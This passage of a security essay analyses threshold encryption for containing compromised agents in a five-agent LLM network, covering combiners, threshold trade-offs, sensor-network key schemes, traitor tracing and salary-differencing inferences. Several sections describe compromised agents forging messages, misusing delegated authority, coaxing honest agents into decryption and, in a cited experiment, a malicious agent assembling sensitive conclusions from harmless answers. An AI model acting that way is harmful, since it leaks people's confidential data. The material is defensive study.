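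### What containment means

Containment limits what an attacker gains from the agents already compromised, whether or not anyone detects the attack. For encrypted messages, a system contains *f* compromised agents if an attacker who controls any *f* agents and pools everything they hold learns nothing about the content of a group message that none of those agents has received in readable form.

Containment determines how much an attacker can read between compromising an agent and being removed. Prevention makes the compromise less likely, detection shortens the time before someone responds, and recovery removes the attacker and repairs the system. The short-lived credentials and behaviour monitoring that Budzyn and colleagues propose are examples of prevention and detection.

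NIST's 2019 report *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* distinguishes goals that a system can meet for some proportion of the time from goals where a single failure is a catastrophe. Secrecy is a goal of the second kind, because once a decryption key leaks, recovering the system cannot make the documents secret again. NIST adds that key theft is often undetectable, and that a system cannot react to an undetected attack.

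Jing and colleagues use "containment" more broadly, applying it to limits on an agent's actions. They argue that containment is difficult without knowing which agent or message caused the failure. This is true of poisoned messages, which somebody has to trace. A decryption threshold doesn't require that knowledge, because it is in place before the attack and works the same way whichever agent is compromised.

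### The claim and its premises

The claim to test is that if *t* is at least 2, one compromised agent reveals no message encrypted to the group. It depends on four premises:

1. The agent holds only one share. If the finance and legal agents run on the same machine, an attacker who takes over that machine gets two.
2. The agent is not the combiner, which sees the plaintext of everything it combines.
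3. The agent has not already received the plaintext. The legal agent has reviewed the draft agreement, so an attacker may find a copy in its files.
4. The other holders do not decrypt on the agent's request. If two honest agents answer whatever the finance agent asks, its own share supplies the third partial decryption.

The claim also assumes that the encryption is sound, because splitting a key does not fix a weak algorithm. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) write in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that recent news about encryption algorithms will affect people's privacy, although better algorithms already exist.

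The claim has been proved mathematically under these conditions. Whether a particular network of agents meets them depends on how the network is configured and how the agents behave, which no proof covers. There are few direct tests on language-model agents.

The premise about requests is the hardest to guarantee. Formal definitions of security assume it. Under the definition in *Threshold Trapdoor Functions and Their Applications* (2018), the attacker can obtain partial decryptions only of fresh encryptions of messages it already knows, which reveal nothing new about anyone else's messages. Shoup and Gennaro's game gives the attacker more freedom but still rules out requests to decrypt the target ciphertext. A real finance agent, however, requests documents as part of its job. The other agents therefore need a rule for deciding which requests to answer, and an attacker may try to manipulate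 them into breaking it.

### What the attacker still gets

An attacker who controls the finance agent's machine reads the agent's inputs and outputs in real time, including the orchestrator's instructions, supplier invoices and the agent's replies. The attacker also sees any archive document the agent opens between Tuesday and Friday. The other agents have no reason to refuse the finance agent's routine requests, because nobody knows yet that it is compromised.

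The attacker may also find documents from earlier tasks, such as last month's, in the agent's files, notes or current conversation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, warns about leaks from the key–value cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Such a leak can let an attacker reconstruct a whole conversation. The company can reduce this exposure by erasing plaintext after each task, but an agent that erases everything has to request the same documents again if it needs them.

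Access rights may be worth more to the attacker than documents. If the finance agent can approve invoices, the attacker can approve one of their own. The survey lists shared memory, delegated tasks and audit records among the things a compromised agent can reach. Such an agent can feed false context to other agents, forge or replay messages, and misuse authority that others have delegated to it. Protected hardware can help establish which program is running and can secure the channel, but neither it nor threshold encryption can guarantee that an authenticated agent is honest.

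Although the share reveals nothing, the attacker can still make the finance agent refuse decryption requests or send false partial decryptions. If every partial decryption must carry a proof of validity, as in the standard definition in *A New Distribution Version of Boneh-Goh-Nissim Cryptosystem* (2019), the combiner can discard false ones, so they do no more harm than a refusal to answer.

All five shares are equally useful to an attacker, but compromising some agents exposes more than compromising others. The research agent may have read few confidential documents, though its reports reach everyone. The coding agent may hold passwords for the company's servers. The legal agent has read the draft agreement, so compromising it exposes that document just as stealing the whole key would. The orchestrator sees every other agent's tasks and results, and many designs would give it another job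 that exposes even more.

### The combiner problem

Someone has to combine the partial decryptions, and that party can read the result. In *Tulva* (2026), a design for threshold homomorphic encryption, combining is a public procedure, so anyone with *t* partial decryptions can do it. The same is true of the ElGamal scheme in the five-agent example. Splitting the key therefore moves the point of exposure from the party that stores the key to the party that collects the partial decryptions.

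The simplest arrangement is a fixed combiner. The orchestrator receives every request, asks three agents for partial decryptions, combines them and forwards the document. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a coordinator of this kind, which learns the combined total of several plants' encrypted data once enough partial decryptions arrive. *What Is Threshold Cryptography*, part of the documentation for the key-management program TKeeper, states that an attacker who takes over the coordinating server cannot extract the key but may observe the results of operations.

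A compromised combiner is still less damaging than a stolen archive key, because it sees only what the holders agree to decrypt. *Client-Server Password Recovery* (2009) presents a slightly modified threshold ElGamal scheme in which a malicious combiner without shares learns nothing from attempts that fall short of the threshold, however many it makes. But if the holders answer any request from the orchestrator, a compromised orchestrator can get the entire archive decrypted one document at a time.

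A compromised orchestrator can also alter what it forwards. *BioZKFHE* (2026), a system for identifying people from encrypted biometric data, lets an untrusted combiner delay or spoil a result, but later checks prevent anyone from accepting a wrong one. The archive has a weaker check, AES-256-GCM, which reveals changes only by someone who does not know the document's key. The orchestrator knows the key because it is the combiner, so it could change the purchase price in the draft agreement and encrypt the altered version, which would pass the check. To catch this, the recipient needs the writer's signature on the document.

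NIST notes that designers may leave such intermediaries, which it calls brokers, out of the count of *n* components that an attacker might compromise. Its example of a broker that one might reasonably trust is a simple web redirector that keeps no records and takes no part in the cryptography. An orchestrator that runs on a language model and reads text from every other agent is very different. Brandão and Peralta suggest starting from the more cautious assumption that a malicious proxy may sit between the clients and the holders.

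The company can avoid the extra reader by having the intended recipient combine the partial decryptions. Suppose the legal agent needs the draft agreement again. It computes its own partial decryption, 16, and receives 18 from the research agent and 4 from the finance agent. For this set of three, the interpolation coefficients are 6 for the research agent and 3 each for the finance and legal agents. The mask is 18<sup>6</sup> × 4<sup>3</sup> × 16<sup>3</sup> modulo 23, which equals 12. Only the legal agent, which was going to read the document anyway, sees the plaintext.

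This works only if nobody else can read the channels that carry the answers. Suppose the company sends them through a gateway that decrypts TLS traffic, and an attacker controls the gateway and has also stolen the coding agent's share. The attacker reads 18 and 4 at the gateway, computes the coding agent's partial decryption, 2, and has the three answers needed. One compromised agent is then enough to read the document, even though it holds only one share and isn't the combiner. If the recipient is a member of staff without a share, all three answers cross the gateway and the attacker doesn't need to compromise any agent.

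In a third arrangement, each holder uses ordinary public-key encryption to encrypt its partial decryption to the recipient's key, and the orchestrator collects and forwards ciphertexts it cannot read. Brandão and Peralta describe related interfaces, including one where the plaintext stays split into shares after decryption and a client might receive each share separately from its holder.

In the messenger arrangement, the orchestrator can't check the proofs of validity because it can't see the values they refer to, so the recipient has to check them and ask for replacements. The holders must also get the recipient's public key from a source the orchestrator doesn't control. Otherwise, a compromised orchestrator could supply its own key under the legal agent's name, and the holders would encrypt their answers to the attacker. The recipient should sign each request so that the orchestrator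 can't forge one.

| Arrangement | Who sees the plaintext | What a compromised orchestrator can read | What the arrangement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator combines | The orchestrator and the recipient | Every document that anyone opens | An orchestrator that stays honest |
| The recipient combines | The recipient | Documents it opens for its own work | A private channel from each holder to the recipient |
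| The orchestrator forwards encrypted answers | The recipient | Documents it opens for its own work | A genuine copy of the recipient's public key at each holder |

Under either of the last two arrangements, the orchestrator is an ordinary holder with respect to the archive. Neither arrangement protects a document from a compromised recipient, and no choice of combiner can.

### Secrecy against availability

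A higher threshold makes it harder to read the archive without permission, but also easier to stop anyone from reading it. Let *f* be the number of compromised agents. They hold *f* shares, so they cannot decrypt by themselves if *t* is at least *f* + 1. If all of them refuse to help, *n* − *f* honest agents remain, so the group can still decrypt if *t* is at most *n* − *f*. Meeting both conditions requires

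*f* + 1 ≤ *t* ≤ *n* − *f*

and such a *t* exists only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. To withstand one compromised agent in both respects, the company needs at least three holders. To withstand two, it needs five, and then only a threshold of three will do. This is the same *n* = 2*t* − 1 that Shamir recommends.

NIST gives the corresponding limits for threshold signatures. The key stays secret with up to *t* − 1 compromised holders, and signing stays available with at most *n* − *t*. In NIST's example of a three-of-three scheme, two holders together learn nothing about the key, but a single holder can block every signature by not responding.

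The table compares three thresholds for the company. The last two rows assume that a staff member requests a document and that each agent is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most compromised agents that still cannot read | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Most compromised agents that still cannot block decryption | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Most compromised agents that can do neither | 1 | 2 | 1 |
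| Further shares needed by an attacker who has one | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Requests that fail because of outages | 0.003% | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| Requests that fail if one agent also refuses to answer | 0.05% | 1.4% | 19% |

All three thresholds contain one compromised agent, but with different safety margins. With two-of-five, the attacker needs help from only one other agent. With four-of-five, the attacker needs help from three others, but can make almost a fifth of requests fail by stopping the finance agent from responding. Three-of-five seems the best default unless the company has a clear reason to care more about one kind of failure.

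A high threshold protects against leaks, which are permanent, but the documents can also be lost permanently if holders lose their shares. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had this problem in its 2025 election. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that three trustees each held part of the decryption key and all three had to take part, which prevented any two from colluding to read the votes. One of them, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part. Yung helped develop threshold RSA in 1994, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. IACR (2025) explains that it could not compute the outcome and had to hold a second election. For the new vote it chose a two-of-three threshold, which tolerates one lost key but lets two trustees collude.

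Adding holders while keeping *t* fixed improves availability when agents crash, but it also gives an attacker more agents to target. An attacker can decrypt a three-of-twenty archive by compromising the three weakest of the twenty agents. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018), in the draft of *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, point out that every extra share enlarges the attack surface, and warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

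The numbers in the table don't measure how hard each attack is. An attacker may be able to block three agents by flooding their network connections, without compromising any of them, but needs three shares to read the archive. NIST similarly notes that the property with the lower threshold is not necessarily the easier one to break.

The limit *n* − *f* also assumes that the combiner can recognise a false partial decryption. If it has no proofs and cannot check the final result, it might choose the polynomial that fits the most answers. The true polynomial fits at least *n* − *f* answers, while a wrong one can fit at most *t* − 1 honest answers and all *f* false ones. The true polynomial is therefore guaranteed to fit the most answers only if *n* is at least *t* + 2*f*, so three-of-five would tolerate one agent giving false answers instead of two. This stricter limit does not apply to the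 archive, because AES-256-GCM would reveal a wrong key and the combiner could try another set of answers.

### Agents that have to read in order to work

One objection to threshold encryption is that a language-model agent can't summarise a contract or answer a question without reading the text. *Security of AI Agents* (2024) notes that encryption prevents some leaks of private data but limits an agent's ability to understand and process what it receives. If the agents regularly exchange readable messages, a compromised agent learns a lot from them, however carefully the company splits its key.

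For live conversation, the objection is largely correct. The finance agent has to read any question the orchestrator sends it, so an attacker on its machine can read it too. Encrypting the question to the whole group would only make it slower to read. Under a three-of-five threshold, a recipient that uses its own share needs two more to read each message, so 200 messages a day require 400 extra requests and 400 replies. Ordinary encryption between each pair of agents would protect the messages from relays with far less overhead.

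An archive is different because agents read only a small part of it at a time. Suppose it holds 10,000 documents and the finance agent opens 50 a week. A thief with an ordinary archive key can read all 10,000 on the first day. Under threshold encryption, if the other holders refuse unusual requests, an attacker who controls the agent for four weeks reads about 200, plus whatever the agent had kept from earlier. The benefit shrinks as the agent reads more. Nothing can protect a private database from a fully corrupted agent that already has access to all of it, a limit *AgentCrypt* (2025) acknowledges in its own design.

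The overhead is also more manageable for an archive, because the holders decrypt only each document's short key, which takes the same work for a two-page letter as for a thousand-page contract. *Seldom* (2024), an anonymity network that can reveal a user's identity if enough authorities agree, handles long messages in much the same way.

A compromised agent may also learn protected information through search. An agent has to find a document before it can ask to open it, and many agents search a shared index built from the text. If that index contains readable excerpts, a compromised agent can learn much of what the encryption was supposed to hide. The company could index only titles and labels, but search would work somewhat less well. Threshold homomorphic encryption might eventually allow searches over encrypted text. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation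 for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a way to ensure that no group of fewer than *t* providers or agents can decrypt the data. Even then, the agent using a search result has to see it in readable form.

Threshold encryption can also protect messages that agents store or relay without reading. If a message has one known recipient, encrypting it to that recipient is simpler and hides it from the relaying agents just as well. A threshold is more useful when nobody has chosen the recipient yet, or when one stolen key should not be enough to decrypt the message. For example, the legal agent might leave an encrypted incident report for whichever manager later investigates.

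Credentials are also good candidates for threshold encryption, because the program that logs in to the bank needs the password but the language model does not. The company can keep the password encrypted to the group and release it only for an approved payment. An attacker who breaks in between payments then finds no readable password, but one who is already on the machine when the password is released can keep it. The company should therefore also change the password after each use or replace it with a short-lived credential.

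## What several compromised agents can decrypt together

An attacker who controls several agents can pool everything they hold. Each compromised agent gives the attacker the documents it has already read, but its share of the archive key is useful only in combination with enough others. Under the three-of-five split, two shares reveal nothing about the key, while three let the attacker reconstruct it and decrypt every document ever encrypted to it.

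### The jump at the threshold

An attacker who has stolen the orchestrator's share, 9, and the research agent's share, 2, knows only that the archive key equals the finance agent's share plus 10, modulo 11. If the attacker also steals the finance agent's share, 8, they can compute the key as 8 + 10 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

From then on the attacker can open the draft agreement, or any other document, without the agents' help. Suppose an old supplier contract has the ciphertext (9, 1). Raising 9 to the power of 7 gives a mask of 4, and 1 divided by 4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. The same key works on all 10,000 documents, and no honest agent receives a request that it could refuse or record.

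Three shares also determine the whole polynomial, so the attacker can calculate the legal agent's share, 5, and the coding agent's, 4, without access to either machine. Common threshold schemes all have this property, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*.

Security proofs cover attackers who corrupt at most *t* − 1 holders. In the game that Boneh and colleagues use to define secrecy, an attacker who corrupts *t* or more automatically loses, so a scheme can satisfy the definition while offering no protection against such an attacker. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues write in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application* that beyond the threshold, "all bets are off".

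Protected hardware can slightly limit what an attacker gains by compromising a third agent. If the attacker can use the three agents' key shares but not copy them, each ciphertext has to go through those agents. The attacker can still decrypt any document this way, but only until the company shuts the agents down.

### Old ciphertexts and separate keys

Ciphertext is easier to steal than shares, and an attacker can copy it first. Someone who copied the archive from the rented server in 2023 and obtains a third share in 2026 can decrypt that copy, including documents the company has since deleted. An attacker can also combine three shares stolen years apart, unless the company refreshed the shares between thefts.

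The company can limit the damage by using more than one key. If the 10,000 documents span five years and the company starts a new key every quarter, each of the 20 keys opens about 500 documents. Shares of different keys don't combine, so an attacker with two shares of every key, 40 in total, still can't read anything.

Using a separate key for each quarter helps only if the shares of those keys are kept in different places. If the same five agents hold shares of all 20 keys, an attacker who compromises three agents gets three shares of each key and can decrypt every quarter's documents. The company could move the shares of old keys to machines that stay switched off until someone needs an old document. Compromising three agents would then expose only the current quarter's key and any old keys in use at the time. If nobody needs a quarter's documents any more, the holders can delete their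 shares of its key. This also makes the attacker's copies of those documents unreadable, as long as fewer than three shares have leaked.

The company can give each project its own key, held by a different set of machines. It might give the shares of an acquisitions key to the legal agent and four machines that hold no shares of the general key. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator, the research agent and the coding agent could then open the general archive but would have no share of the acquisitions key. The company would have more keys to generate and back up, and an attacker could read a document that belongs to two projects by compromising enough holders of either project's key.

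### Blom's scheme

As with threshold encryption, the loss jumps in several other designs that researchers studied for sensor networks. These networks consist of hundreds or thousands of cheap devices that take measurements and report them by radio. In the early 2000s the devices lacked the computing power for public-key encryption, so their owners had to install keys before scattering the devices, and anyone could pick one up and read its memory. AI agents on ordinary servers don't need such schemes because they can use Diffie–Hellman, but the schemes show how differently losses can grow with the number of compromised nodes.

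In Blom's scheme, a trusted party gives each node a few secret numbers from which it can calculate a separate key for every other node. Du, Deng and colleagues (2005), in *A Pairwise Key Pre-Distribution Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks*, describe it with matrices, but a polynomial in two variables does the same job. Suppose the trusted party picks this one, modulo 11:

*F*(*x*, *y*) = 5 + 3(*x* + *y*) + 2*xy*

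Swapping *x* and *y* doesn't change the polynomial's value. Each agent receives the polynomial with its own number in place of *x*, so the orchestrator, agent 1, stores 8 + 5*y* and the research agent, agent 2, stores 7*y*. To find their common key, the orchestrator sets *y* to 2 and gets 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The research agent sets *y* to 1 and also gets 7. Each agent stores two numbers instead of four keys.

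An attacker who compromises only the orchestrator learns the numbers 8 and 5, but the key between the finance and legal agents could still be any of the eleven possible values. If the attacker also compromises the research agent, they can combine both agents' numbers to recover the coefficients 5, 3 and 2 of the original polynomial and compute all ten keys. In general, if each agent stores *t* numbers, an attacker who compromises *t* − 1 agents learns nothing about the keys the other agents share with each other, but can compute every key in the network after compromising one more.

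This happened to High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a widely used system that encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. HDCP used a close relative of Blom's scheme. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the keys of 40 suitable devices were enough to calculate the system's master secret in a few seconds. Forty devices picked at random would be suitable about 30% of the time, and a random fifty would almost always include a suitable forty. The threshold of 40 offered little protection, because an attacker could get 10,000 key pairs with a $16,000 manufacturer's licence instead of breaking into devices.

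The HDCP master key appeared online in 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was real, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The abstract of *The master key*, a 2024 talk at 38C3 by someone involved, attributes the key to public sources and "a bunch of cheapish hardware". Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone with the master key can work out the private keys of devices whose connection they observe, or create keys for unlicensed devices. Blacklisting stolen keys doesn't help, since the attacker can generate new ones.

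### Random key predistribution

*A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) proposes a scheme in which the amount that compromised nodes can decrypt grows gradually with their number, without a sudden jump. Each node receives *k* keys picked at random from a pool of *P*. Neighbours that share a key use it, and those that don't can set one up through other nodes. With 250 keys per node from a pool of 100,000, a network of 10,000 nodes is almost certain to be connected.

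Since many nodes hold the same keys, a captured node can expose conversations between others. The chance that it holds the key to any particular link is *k*/*P*, or 0.25% in this case. The chance that *f* captured nodes all lack that key is (1 − *k*/*P*)<sup>*f*</sup>, so the attacker can read this fraction of the links between the remaining nodes:

1 − (1 − *k*/*P*)<sup>*f*</sup>

Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, calculated that with 200 keys per node, capturing 50 nodes exposes 9.52% of the other links. Their settings imply a pool of about 100,000 keys. The fraction depends on the number of captured nodes, not the size of the network, so in a network of 10,000 nodes, capturing 0.5% of them exposes almost a tenth of the links between the rest.

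The table applies the formula to larger attacks and compares it with Blom's scheme when each node stores 200 numbers.

| Captured nodes | Other links exposed, random predistribution | Other links exposed, Blom's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 199 | 32.9% | 0% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 100% |

Blom's scheme is better against an attacker who captures fewer than 200 nodes, but much worse once the attacker reaches that number. Chan and colleagues argue for prioritizing protection against small attacks, because these are easier to mount and to hide. A hundred silent sensors are harder to mistake for radio interference than one is. They therefore propose a variant in which two nodes need at least two keys in common. It cuts the loss from 50 captured nodes to 4.74%, but exposes more than the original scheme once the attacker has captured a large number, because it needs a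 smaller key pool. The same argument supports a decryption threshold, provided that compromising many agents is harder than compromising a few, which may not be true if they share software.

These figures assume that sensors are captured at random. An attacker who can choose which sensors to capture will do better. In the simplest version, nodes openly announce which keys they hold, so an eavesdropper can pick the nodes that together hold the largest share of the key pool.

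Recorded traffic is a problem here too. If two nodes try to protect their link by agreeing on a new key over it, an attacker who recorded that exchange and later finds the old key can read the new one. Chan and colleagues suggest sending random numbers through several neighbours and mixing them all into the new key, so that the attacker has to break the original link and every other route. If the attacker can read 10% of links and three neighbours help, the chance of reading the strengthened link falls to 1 in 1,458. This takes roughly ten times as much traffic as the basic setup.

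Du and colleagues combine the two approaches. They run 50 separate copies of Blom's scheme and give each node the numbers for four of them. If each node can store 200 numbers, an attacker who captures nodes at random probably needs several hundred nodes to break even one copy, compared with 200 to break a single large one. In exchange, only 29% of neighbouring nodes can calculate a common key directly.

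Chan and colleagues also describe a scheme in which no two pairs of nodes use the same key, so capturing any number of nodes doesn't expose conversations between the others. The five agents' pairwise keys have this property too.

### Ramp schemes

A ramp scheme has two thresholds. A coalition below the lower threshold learns nothing, one that reaches the upper threshold learns the whole secret, and one in between learns part of it.

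Suppose the company uses the polynomial from the earlier example, 7 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>, to hide two numbers, *a* = 7 and *b* = 1. These are the first two coefficients, so only the coefficient of *x*<sup>2</sup> is random. The shares are the same as before, and an attacker with one share still learns nothing about the pair. An attacker with the shares 9 and 2 can cancel out the random coefficient, which leaves the equation 3*a* + 2*b* = 1 modulo 11. Only 11 of the 121 possible pairs satisfy this equation. With a third share, the attacker can compute both numbers.

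Each share is only half as long as the secret, which saves space if the secret is a large file. But the partial leak can be serious for readable text. If *a* and *b* stood for two passages of a contract, an attacker who guessed the first could calculate the second from the equation. The same leak matters much less for a random 256-bit document key, because it leaves 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, far too many to try.

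Some schemes have two thresholds for technical reasons rather than to save space. Das, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing*, propose a plausibly quantum-resistant scheme in which decryption takes a larger coalition than the security guarantee covers. A company using such a scheme should plan around the lower threshold, since the guarantee doesn't cover coalitions between the two.

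### Access structures

A plain threshold gives all agents equal weight, though the company may trust some more than others. An access structure is a list of the combinations of holders that can decrypt, such as "any three of five" or "the legal agent plus any two others."

To build the second rule, the company splits the archive key, 7, into two numbers that add up to it modulo 11, such as 4 and 3. The legal agent gets the 4. The company then shares the 3 among the other four agents with a threshold of two, using the line 3 + 5*x*. The orchestrator gets 8, the research agent 2, the finance agent 7 and the coding agent 6.

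Suppose an attacker compromises the orchestrator, the finance agent and the coding agent. Under three-of-five, this coalition could read the whole archive. Under the new rule, it can recover the 3 but knows nothing about the legal agent's number, so the key could still be anything from 0 to 10. Compromising the research agent as well wouldn't help the attacker. Of the ten possible coalitions of three agents, the rule blocks the four that leave out the legal agent.

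The agents can still decrypt without rebuilding the key. For the draft agreement, whose ciphertext is (8, 16), the legal agent computes 8<sup>4</sup>, which reduces to 2. Two of the other agents produce partial decryptions that combine to 8<sup>3</sup>, which reduces to 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, the usual mask.

Under this rule, nobody can decrypt anything without the legal agent. If each agent is offline 5% of the time, about 5% of staff requests fail, compared with 0.12% under three-of-five. An attacker who only wants to block access to the archive has to stop one agent instead of three, and if the legal agent's number is lost without a backup, nobody can decrypt the archive again. The rule also relies on the legal agent being harder to compromise than the others, which is questionable because it reads contracts sent by outsiders.

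Giving some agents extra shares can produce the same rule. For example, if the legal agent holds three of seven shares, four other agents hold one each, and decryption requires five shares, then the legal agent and any two others can decrypt. The other four agents have only four shares between them, so they cannot decrypt without the legal agent.

Extra shares can't produce every rule, however. Suppose the company wants the orchestrator and the legal agent to be able to decrypt together, and the finance agent and the coding agent to be able to do the same, but no other pair. Each approved pair needs at least *t* shares, so the four agents hold at least 2*t* in total. If the orchestrator and the finance agent have fewer than *t*, the legal and coding agents must have more than *t*, so they can decrypt without approval. The company can instead split the key separately for each approved pair.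 This method works for any list of combinations, as long as adding an agent to an approved group never takes away its access, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Such a rule could also require agents that run different software, which is useful if one faulty component can compromise several agents at once.

### Tracing holders who sell access

Holders can also leak their shares on purpose. This is a bigger concern when the agents belong to different companies, each of which could profit from selling access to the common archive. With ordinary threshold encryption, three of the five owners could sell the number 7 without risk of being identified, because any three holders could have calculated it. They could also sell the legal and coding agents' shares and let those agents' owners take the blame.

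In a paper presented in 2024, Boneh and colleagues introduced threshold traitor tracing to make such sales risky. They assume the sellers hand over a decoder, a program that decrypts ciphertexts but may hide how it does so. An investigator who gets hold of the decoder, perhaps from a whistleblower, can learn who built it just by running it on chosen inputs.

In the new scheme, each holder has a codeword, a long string of zeros and ones. Every position has a left key and a right key, and a holder receives the left key if its codeword has a 0 there and the right key if it has a 1. To encrypt, the sender picks a position at random and produces a ciphertext with a left and a right half. Any *t* holders can decrypt it together, whatever mix of left and right keys they have. But a coalition with only left keys at that position can't tell whether the right half is genuine.

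The investigator uses this blind spot:

1. Choose a position and prepare ciphertexts whose right half doesn't match the left.
2. Run the decoder on them. If it works as well as usual, write down 0. If it does worse, at least one of its makers had a right key, so write down 1.
3. Repeat this for the other positions and compare the resulting string with the holders' codewords.

Suppose two of the sellers have the codewords 00110 and 10100. They agree in the second, third and fifth positions, so if no one else was involved, the string must have 0, 1 and 0 there. The other two positions could each be 0 or 1. Real codewords are much longer and are designed so that even a mixed string points to at least one seller. The holders' keys are therefore long, but the ciphertexts stay short.

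Boneh and colleagues prove that tracing almost always identifies at least one member of the coalition and almost never an innocent holder. The proof assumes that the decoder treats each ciphertext independently. Sellers who run a live decryption service can break this assumption by watching for odd ciphertexts and shutting the service down if one appears. Boneh and colleagues reply that buyers may not want such a service, because the sellers would see each plaintext first and could exploit it. This argument is good for financial trades, where a few seconds can matter, but weaker for an archive of old contracts.

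An investigator can also trace some decoders built by fewer than *t* holders. These decoders need extra partial decryptions to work. If the decoder accepts any large enough set of them, the investigator can identify one of its makers. If it works only with exactly the missing number, the investigator can confirm a suspected coalition but can't find one without a suspect to test.

The original scheme also requires a tracing key, created together with the other keys. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, object that this leaves tracing in the hands of one authority. More fundamentally, the scheme does not resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. The usual defence is to reject malformed ciphertexts, but tracing depends on the decoder accepting them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues solve this by having the sender sign each ciphertext with a key made for that ciphertext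 alone. Altering a ciphertext then invalidates its signature, but an investigator can still create and sign a new, malformed one.

A coalition has at least *t* members, so finding one of them may leave most of the sellers unidentified. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) proves that with all existing tracing techniques, identifying nearly *t* sellers requires ciphertexts that grow at least in proportion to *t*. The paper's scheme based on standard tools can identify *t* sellers, but its ciphertexts grow with the square of *t*. Ciphertexts of that size would be manageable for five agents but burdensome for several hundred.

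Another limit of tracing for AI agents is that it identifies whose keys went into the decoder but not how they got there. A traced agent's owner may have sold its keys or had them stolen. The threat of punishment deters only owners who would sell, but in either case investigators learn which agent to examine first.

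## What several compromised agents can infer without decrypting

Suppose an attacker controls the finance agent and the legal agent. Under the three-of-five split, their two shares reveal nothing about the archive key. But the finance agent has planned a five-person team's budget and has the team's salary total, $410,000. The legal agent has reviewed an insurance contract for four of the same people and has their salary total, $330,000. Without decrypting anything, the attacker can subtract one total from the other and learn that the fifth person earns $80,000, a figure neither agent had on its own.

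If two agents hold totals for groups that differ by one person, they can subtract one total from the other to find that person's figure. This is called differencing. A rule that every total must cover at least four people would not prevent it, since both totals can meet that requirement. One agent can do it alone if it sees a team's total before and after somebody leaves.

Other inferences take more agents. Suppose three colleagues' salaries add up in pairs to 150, 160 and 170, and three agents each know a different one of these sums. Two of the agents can only work out the difference between two of the salaries, but all three together can calculate that the salaries are 70, 80 and 90. The number of agents an attacker needs depends on what the agents know, not on *t*.

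Yang and colleagues call a security effect composition-induced if it appears only when several agents or steps are combined. One test is to remove the link between the agents and see whether the effect disappears. The salary inference passes this test, because either total alone is harmless. Many of the leaks measured in agent networks would fail it, because a single agent ended up with the whole secret.

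### Why a higher threshold doesn't help

The attacker in these examples never uses a share, so the number of shares needed for decryption doesn't matter. Even if decryption required all five shares, the finance and legal agents would still have the figures 410 and 330.

Security proofs such as Shoup and Gennaro's don't rule out this kind of inference, because they limit what an attacker can learn from a ciphertext but not what it can work out from plaintext it already has. If the archive contains a payroll file that lists the salary of 80, containment has failed because the attacker now knows part of that file, even though the encryption worked and neither agent opened it.

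Computing the totals on encrypted data would not help either, because the two agents would still receive the results. A higher threshold might help indirectly if it led the holders to refuse more requests, so that each agent read fewer documents. But the company could get the same benefit at any threshold by making its rule about requests stricter.

### Combining harmless answers

The same thing can happen with facts that aren't numbers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One links customer numbers to names, another links the same numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and conclude that he is checking himself for one.

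Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions. A single malicious agent, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned honest agents one at a time and combined their answers. The attacker did not control the agents it questioned, so the experiment did not test several compromised agents pooling what they know. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, which makes the results close to a worst case.

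The table shows how often the honest agents completely prevented the sensitive conclusion, followed by how often a harmless task succeeded.

| How the honest agents decide whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reasons step by step from its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Each also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
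| All share their records and vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Voting looks like the best of the three, since it blocked most attacks without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. However, the agents in the last two rows also had a list of sensitive combinations. A real company would have to identify these in advance, and might well miss the one involving blood pressure monitors.

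Voting also depends on honest voters. A single objection blocks an answer, so one compromised voter could stop all work that depends on other agents' data. The voters share the questions and answers so far, which would give a compromised voter the fragments that the vote is supposed to keep apart. And no rule about answering questions would stop a coalition that already holds all three tables, because it doesn't need to ask anyone.

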